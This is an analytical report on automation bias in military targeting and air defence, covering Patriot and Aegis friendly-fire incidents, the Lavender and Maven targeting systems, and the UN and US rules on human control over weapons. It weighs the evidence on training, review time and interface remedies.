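Patriot's friendly-fire rate is much higher per engagement than per coalition flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly destroyed them all. Hawley counts 11 engagements in total, of which two (18%) hit a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so Patriot hit about one flight in 20,500. An over-reliance rate can't be calculated from either figure without knowing how often Patriot wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a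 missile and the crew held fire.

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Training was also poorly matched to that war. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. This loss of skill was in addition to the problem found in the simulator studies, where people lost track of events while a machine did the work.

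This problem is worse because emergencies are rare. Hawley recalls a general asking how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Army and Navy practice

Operators of both Patriot and Aegis could identify targets themselves, have the system recommend targets, or let it fire by itself unless someone intervened. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to argue that an organisation's rules and training can make automation bias more or less likely, even when the technology is much the same.

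Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so the habit of trusting Patriot seems to have persisted in the mode meant to guard against it. The Navy had several qualified sailors assess each aircraft and warned them in its training material that transponder equipment could fail.

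But distrust of equipment does not necessarily make a crew slower to fire, because the crew may still follow a rule that favors attacking when in doubt. The same Navy manual, from 1991, told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and had received no correct transponder reply. The *Vincennes* crew had begun with a similar assumption.

The comparison also rests on very few accidents. Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement than most aircraft do, so the Army may have had good reasons to automate more. Hawley, who is generally sceptical of automatic operation, accepts that ballistic missile defence is too fast and complex for a person to control each step.

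The Navy's practice has not prevented later mistakes either. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The crew of the destroyed jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators blamed long-standing miscommunication and found that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" that the control room team could not restore. Having more people in the control room is a safeguard only if at least one of them understands the situation correctly and the others listen.

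Tighter human control can also make a defence too slow. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and that the units were lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but according to Hawley it did not substantially lengthen their training.

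### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used AI to propose targets in Gaza. Common Dreams reports that a system called Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while one called Lavender marks people. Both are advisory because a person has to approve an attack.

The best-known account of how officers used Lavender is Abraham's (2024) *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or the basis for the machine's selections.

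Other outlets repeated further figures from the investigation. Democracy Now! reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* says officers knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male could remove a woman the system had marked, but not a man with no link to an armed group.

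The Israeli military described a more demanding procedure, saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes this statement and also cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that a human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

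Later reporting has also challenged the 20-second account. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin in a footnote to their West Point article, where they say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

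Israel's use of AI to help find targets is well established, but the figures of 20 seconds, 10% and 37,000 are allegations from insiders. Not all of them contradict the military's statement, which describes what analysts must do but not how long they took. Practice may also have differed between units or changed during the war, and one officer's 20 seconds might have followed a longer examination by someone else. The claim that no one had to look at the raw intelligence is harder to reconcile with a duty to examine each target independently.

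The number of targets alone would not have required officers to decide in 20 seconds. Checking 37,000 names once at that speed takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 analysts could finish in 30 eight-hour days. A serious review might take far longer than ten minutes per name, and analysts would have to repeat parts of it as people moved. But if officers did spend only seconds on each name, their commanders had probably chosen speed over a longer check that a large army could have staffed.

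### Individual bias and command policy

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be deferring to the machine, like the people in the drone simulation who gave up their own answers because a robot disagreed. The officer may also be following a commander's decision that a place on the list is enough, and could approve every name despite serious doubts about the machine. Abraham disagrees with Kahn and colleagues about how long approvals take, but both accounts describe standards that commanders set.

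An invented example shows how much those standards can matter. Suppose software scores people by how likely they are to be fighters, and a commander chooses the score at which someone becomes a target. With a strict threshold, the system marks 100 people, six of them wrongly. With a permissive one, it marks 300 people, 60 of them wrongly. The table gives the number of mistaken targets that analysts approve.

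| Analysts' behaviour | Strict threshold | Permissive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 6 | 60 |
| Reject half of the mistakes | 3 | 30 |

In this example, training analysts to resist automation bias would halve the errors, while a stricter threshold would cut them by 90%. Careful analysts using the permissive threshold approve five times as many mistakes as careless analysts using the strict one. A commander might still reject the strict threshold because it would also miss many real fighters.

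Civilian deaths are an even less direct measure of deference. Abraham also reports a permissive policy on civilian casualties, and Democracy Now! describes another system, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked people on the list so the military could attack them at home at night with their families. Such a strike can kill a family even if Lavender identified the target correctly. The deaths would then result from the choice of time and place and the number of casualties commanders accepted.

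Command policy shaped the air-defence accidents too. After an Iraqi jet hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado also acted within its rules. But policy and individual bias cannot be fully separated, because an army that trains its crews to trust a system can produce the bias that an experimenter would later measure.

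In the Israeli experiment, personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI. But the experiment measured individual judgement, so it cannot show what the same people would do under a standing order to accept a list. A military could use its own records to investigate whether quick approvals come from such orders or from individual deference to the AI. If approvals slowed sharply after commanders began requiring officers to look at the raw intelligence, the orders were at least partly responsible for the earlier speed. If officers still approved names in seconds without opening the files, individual deference would be a better explanation.

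### Maven in the war against Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and machine learning to combine data and identify targets. According to the West Point article, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to cut the time accurate targeting took by a factor of 100. Twenty people using it performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

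In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had previously taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues, who cite reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, say that such systems were a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Shereshevsky also refers to reports that AI decision-support systems played a central role in US and Israeli operations in the war.

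These reports concern speed and scale, neither of which measures human review. Suppose a commander must decide within six hours, and information that used to take five hours now arrives in ten minutes. The commander gains almost five hours to question it. But if the commander uses that time to approve more strikes, each target may receive less attention than before.

The staffing figures raise the same issue. If a 2,000-person cell spent ten hours of work on each target, 20 people producing the same number of targets in the same time could spend only six minutes on each. Losing those hours would be harmless if people had spent them copying coordinates between computers, but not if they had spent them checking whether a building was still a barracks. US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but that does not show how many of Maven's suggestions officers rejected in Iran, or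 why.

The number of targets also doesn't measure how much civilian harm Maven caused or prevented. For any strike that killed civilians, investigators would need to know whether Maven proposed the target, what the officer saw before approving it, and whether the weapon hit the intended place. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without the software. Shereshevsky leaves that question open for urban wars between bitter enemies, since armies might target widely even without AI. The separate argument that AI multiplies the number of lawful targets does not depend on officers making mistakes.

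### Errors that never became accidents

Most of these cases are public because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose one Patriot crew faces ten false alarms and fires on one, while another faces a single false alarm and fires. Each crew has one accident, but their over-reliance rates are 10% and 100%. Investigators who start from an accident would not normally count the nine false alarms that the first crew caught.

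Such successes sometimes appear in the records by chance. The *Gettysburg* crew targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it, and the public learned of this only because investigators were examining the attacks on the other two. A crew's mistake in dismissing a real warning can also stay hidden, because there may be no inquiry if the missile misses.

Outsiders do not know how many of the approvals made with Lavender and Maven were correct. Even knowing the approval rate would help little, because it does not distinguish rejected mistakes from rejected sound targets.

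Testimony cannot reliably fill these gaps. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe, in his first public account of the *Vincennes* shootdown, described the airliner as diving outside its flight corridor, but investigators found that it had been climbing inside it. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. According to the data tapes, the airliner was at that altitude at a range of six miles only when it was falling towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Officers could similarly overestimate or underestimate how long they spent on each of Lavender's targets, but the software's logs, if it kept them, could show when an officer opened each file and when they approved the target.

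## What rules on human control assume, compared with the findings

Governments have written most of their rules on human control for weapons that can fire by themselves. Yet the AI that drew the most attention in Gaza and Iran recommended targets to people. The rules also depend on those people noticing a wrong target in time and being willing to overrule the software.

### The main texts and what they cover

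The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon and what to use it against. The directive covers some advisory AI, because semi-autonomous weapons include those that propose a target and wait for an operator to decide. It doesn't clearly cover separate targeting software such as Maven, which is not itself a weapon. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes US policy as applying the directive's phrase about human judgment to the full range of military AI.

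The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding. Under its clause on automation bias, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and avoid relying on it too much. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

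A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and make sure someone could deactivate it in time. They were also to provide training and understandable interfaces, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

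These provisions of the draft applied only to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They would not cover an officer who approves a strike on a truck because separate software recommended it. The clause on automation bias therefore excluded people acting on software recommendations, the setting in which researchers have mostly measured that bias.

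The group adopted a different text by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL:Talk!, examines its definition of autonomous weapons. The December draft required a weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they operate together and be capable of finding and engaging a target without human intervention. Sari says that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, this could cover a component just because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to include that component in the legal reviews that the law of war requires for new weapons. On that reading, the definition could cover software that recommends trucks as targets to an officer if the same software can also direct a weapon that fires unaided. Sari says it is unclear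 whether states intended such a broad scope.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the September text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. States decided in November not to start negotiations. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had first won majority support at the convention's review conference, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

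Because the conference works by consensus, any state can block a decision. According to Løvold, Russia refused the word "negotiate", and the final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

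The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict all others. The ICRC also holds that AI, including advisory AI, should support human decisions and not impair or replace them. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024), a post on the ICRC's blog, proposed limits on the design and use of decision-support systems.

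| Text | Status | Human role | Does it cover advisory AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal US policy | Appropriate levels of judgment over force | Weapons that propose targets, but not clearly separate software |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Voluntary | Trained users who understand the system's limits | Yes |
| UN expert group's draft (2025) | Draft, since replaced | Context-appropriate judgement and control | Only if the system can also attack without an operator |
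| Red Cross position | Recommendation to states | Humans make the decisions, with AI in support | Yes |

Broader talks on military AI have lost support too. More than 60 countries signed the 2024 text from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next one, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to align these talks with those on autonomous weapons. If the two sets of talks stay separate, advisory systems are likely to remain governed mostly by voluntary commitments.

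### Judgment, control and meaningful control

Campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", more readily allows a person to make the important decisions before the weapon is running.

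Suppose a commander switches on a drone for an hour above a road that has had no civilian traffic all week, and the drone destroys a truck delivering water. The commander judged the place and time carefully, which might satisfy the American standard. Under the standard of meaningful human control, one would also ask whether the commander knew that the classifier could confuse water tanks with rocket tubes and whether anyone could have stopped the drone.

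Supporters of the American wording can reply that direct control sometimes makes a machine less safe. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 jets taking off from aircraft carriers. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make crashes more likely, but they are still responsible for the aircraft. The analogy is weaker for identifying targets, because a bad launch is obvious within seconds, whereas a targeting crew may never learn whether it identified the target correctly.

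Small changes in wording can matter in these negotiations. According to a UN transcript of the September session, a Greek delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, "human" might describe only the judgment.

None of these phrases sets a level of performance. Two armies could both claim to exercise appropriate judgment even if officers in one caught 90% of the software's mistakes and officers in the other caught 10%. A military could measure this by putting known errors into a realistic exercise and counting how many its officers catch. The December draft called for realistic simulations to understand what the weapon can do, and the same exercises could test the people who supervise it.

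### Whether approval amounts to control

Requiring approval lets a person stop a strike, and people sometimes do. Pilots in Hancock's simulator apparently caught most of the computer's wrong weapon choices when they controlled the release. The requirement also stops a strike when the operator is too busy to respond.

But people can have this power and still follow the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Of those using a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. The pilots had full authority over the engines and could see evidence that the checklist was wrong, so they would count as being in control under most legal standards.

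The many reversals in Holbrook's drone-strike simulation suggest that people defer to a machine's advice, though the West Point cadets deferred far less. Requiring human approval is therefore a safeguard against a machine that acts while nobody is paying attention, but a much less certain one when the machine's advice can influence the person who approves.

People can also influence a machine's attacks without approving each one. Unlike a veto, limits on area, time and target type apply even when the supervisor is distracted. The health professionals whose priorities shaped the triage software had this kind of influence, though they did not feel they had it. Researchers have not tested how well commanders choose such limits, or whether they widen them after a few successful missions.

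### Time to find an error

The December draft required that someone be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", but it set no minimum time for checking a target. It would have limited how many engagements an autonomous weapon could undertake, but not how many recommendations a person could approve in an hour.

Some evidence suggests that people can decide well under pressure. French aircrew usually chose the more reliable source within five seconds, and time pressure did not make Belgian participants more likely to follow obviously wrong recommendations. But both tasks made the useful information easy to see. The French screen displayed each source's reliability, which may not be available for a particular decision in a real system.

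The evidence against the assumption comes from tasks where people had to work out themselves that something was wrong. People took longer to answer correctly when an aid gave wrong advice, and students whose air traffic software acted on its own took 12 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it had missed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little information as well as too little time.

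Commanders have to fix a shortage of review time, because they decide how many targets each officer reviews. An instruction to reduce automation bias does not give officers more time.

A fixed minimum review time would be hard to apply to every weapon. Ten minutes might be reasonable for a person on a target list, but it would make missile defence impossible. An officer could also let the ten minutes pass without opening the file. A rule might therefore have to specify what the officer checks as well as how long the check lasts, and vary both by type of target.

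### Whether advice is safer than action

Treaty talks that cover only autonomous weapons imply that a system needing approval is less dangerous. When both systems do the same work, this is true if nobody responds to the request for approval, and the small MIT experiment supported it.

The difference between software that recommends an action and software that carries it out is less certain once the human is paying attention. The simulator research suggested that risk may increase when software chooses an action, whether or not it also carries it out, and that people can treat advice from a highly accurate aid almost as a command.

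The number of targets also matters. If a system puts forward *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and people let through a share *p* of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken strikes is *N* × *e* × *p*. If no one can stop the system from acting, *p* is 1.

| Invented example | Targets a day | Wrong targets | Wrong targets let through | Mistaken strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
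| Advisory system | 50 | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| Autonomous system doing the same work | 50 | 10% | 100% | 5 |
| Autonomous system with a limit of four strikes | 4 | 10% | 100% | 0.4 |

For the same 50 targets, human review prevents two mistaken strikes a day, but the advisory system still causes more than seven times as many mistaken strikes as the autonomous weapon with a strict limit. Armies may well use the two systems this way, because a commander is likely to restrict a weapon that fires by itself and may see less need to restrict software that only recommends. Rules that apply only to the autonomous weapon would strengthen that tendency.

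### What training changes

Nearly every text relies on training. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues list training, design and procedures as ways to reduce automation bias. Comparisons of West Point cadets with civilians and of French aircrew with students are consistent with a benefit from training, but neither isolates its effect.

But professional experience does not reliably protect people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong AI advice made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced followed it most. In a 1998 study by Mosier and others, by contrast, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

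Experiments on training aimed at automation bias have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that the training made students less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the automation had missed. In a follow-up with professional aircrews, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had an effect.

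One explanation may be that people make these errors for different reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early work by Skitka and others, when all the contrary evidence was easy to see, believing that the computer was superior strongly predicted whether people obeyed it. When evidence was harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered much more. A lecture about the limits of AI might therefore help an officer who already has the morning's footage on the screen, but one who has to request it from another unit probably needs a faster way to get it.

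The EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, has a similar weakness. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI to make users aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In an army, the context would include the commander's daily target quota and the consequences for an officer who rejects too many recommendations.

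Training can also teach the wrong lesson, as it did for the Patriot crews in 2003. Their programme would satisfy a clause that merely requires training, and so would one in which crews practise finding the system's mistakes.

### Explanations and other remedies

In another transcript from the September UN talks, a delegate welcomed wording on predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control. Experiments only partly support this. Explanations improved accuracy in one task but did not help people correct wrong advice in another. The Israeli study does not establish whether they improve judgement about strikes.

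Traceability has a different use. Logs cannot stop the strike in progress, but they can help investigators afterwards.

Researchers have also tested ways to change how people receive advice, mostly in civilian tasks.

**Displayed confidence.** In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a simulated aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence change from case to case. The second group had fewer stalls and more often reversed a response that was not working. Parasuraman and Manzey's review likewise found more automation bias when people lacked such feedback. A confidence display would help a targeting officer only if it were accurate for the kind of vehicle in view, and a classifier can report high confidence when it misidentifies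 a type that was rare in its training data.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make 199 people think about an AI's suggestions on meals: having them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these techniques reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A military that chose its software based on operators' preferences could therefore reject the most effective version.

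Two-person crews in *Automation Bias and Errors* missed as many problems and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. This suggests that simply requiring a second signature may not help, but the crew members worked together, so the result doesn't show that a separate check would fail. If two officers each let through 60% of mistaken targets and their errors are independent, only 36% get past both. If the second officer always follows the first, the figure stays at 60%. For their errors to be closer to independent, the second officer would need to examine the evidence without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first officer's decision.

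Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further tools, which they expect to reduce automation bias. A "reflection machine" questions users about their reasoning, and a "defeater" presents a reason to doubt the recommendation. For the truck, the reflection machine might ask the officer what would distinguish a launcher from a water carrier, and the defeater might show the footage of the driver unloading water. Neither tool will help much when the officer has only 20 seconds, and a defeater can present only evidence that someone has collected.

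### False assurance or exaggerated fear

Kahn argues that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. The person may rely too much on the machine, and having to approve every step can add to the mental load the software was supposed to reduce. Kahn would rather make militaries responsible for testing, training and procedures, which they can control more closely than a civilian company can control its customers.

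Shereshevsky, citing the Israeli experiment, warns that the assumption that people rubber-stamp AI advice may become conventional wisdom just by being repeated. If lawmakers design rules around a bias that is rare in practice, they may neglect the conditions in which people reject good advice.

Kahn and Shereshevsky disagree less than they seem to. Kahn's argument requires only that human approval can fail, and the experiments and accidents show that it can. Shereshevsky disputes the stronger claim that approval usually means nothing, and there is too little evidence from realistic targeting tasks to establish that claim. But the Israeli result compares AI with human sources, so it is not a reason to treat approval as sufficient.

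The disagreement matters in practice because a remedy for deference can increase aversion. Officers trained to be more suspicious of everything the software tells them may stop more mistaken strikes, but they may also ignore a correct warning that a truck is civilian. There is some evidence for this risk, since Australian cadets seem to have disregarded correct labels on unarmed strangers. A military testing a remedy would have to count both kinds of error.

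The balance may also change over time. Horowitz, writing mainly about nuclear weapons, expects people to overestimate a new technology at first and then, as it improves and experience reduces their automation bias, to trust it less than it deserves. That pattern is plausible for a system that changes little for years. But if a military updates its targeting software every few months, officers may have gained their experience on a version that is no longer in use.

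### More lawful targets

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI can erode restraint in war by producing far more lawful targets, a problem that even perfect review would not solve. Their argument is theoretical and assumes no automation bias, misidentification or illegal order.

One argument starts from the law of war, which prohibits some attacks and permits others but doesn't oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. Many people were spared because armies could not carry out every attack the law allowed. Decision-support systems let armies carry out more of those attacks, and the danger is greatest where hostility has already weakened the other reasons for restraint.

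The rule of proportionality does not limit total civilian deaths, because it compares the expected civilian harm from each attack with that attack's military advantage. For example, 100 strikes a year might each kill one civilian and all be proportionate. If software finds enough targets for 5,000 similar strikes, those strikes would kill 5,000 civilians, and each may still be lawful. A careful officer who reviews them one at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

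Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter version of proportionality for strikes that AI helped to plan. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that states would struggle to define "high value", and that the defending side might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

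A threshold of one civilian death would permit all 5,000 strikes in the example, because it limits the harm from each strike but not the total. Restricting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets would reduce their number, which is closer to the original concern. Either rule would give commanders a reason to describe a strike as the work of human analysts, and that claim would be hard to disprove once software handles most intelligence work.

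Critics can reply that finding targets faster might shorten a war, or that better identification might make each strike less harmful. Shereshevsky agrees that AI could help distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. In the example, though, 50 times as many strikes would kill fewer civilians only if the average number killed per strike fell by more than 98%. Restricting the software would also save fewer lives if armies would attack almost as widely without it.
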